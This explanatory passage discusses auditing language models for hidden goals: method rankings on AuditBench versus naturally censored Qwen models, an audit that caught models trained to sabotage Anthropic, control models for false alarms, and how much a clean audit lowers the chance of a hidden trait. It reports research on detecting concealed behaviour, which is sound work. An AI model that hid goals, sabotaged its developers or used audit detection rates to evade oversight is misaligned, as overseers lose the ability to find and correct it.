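The best method can change when the suppression isn't planted. In the naturally censored Qwen models, continuing the user's turn made answers worse and steering towards truthfulness helped, the reverse of their effects in AuditBench. The Qwen study counted recovered facts, while AuditBench counted correct guesses about a behavior, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the contrast is still a good reason not to choose a method for the Dorvexin chatbot from a benchmark ranking alone.

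Tests with planted traits also need models without them, to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither control. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so this was an easier test than AuditBench. With only two controls, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

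Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors can't find a hidden goal in a model, that provides some assurance that it has none. The strength of that assurance depends on how often the auditors would find a hidden goal if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would find such a trait 86.6% of the time, the rate for text completion in the easiest AuditBench group, a clean audit lowers the chance to 1.5%. If they would find it only 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest group, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their groups best represents future commercial models.
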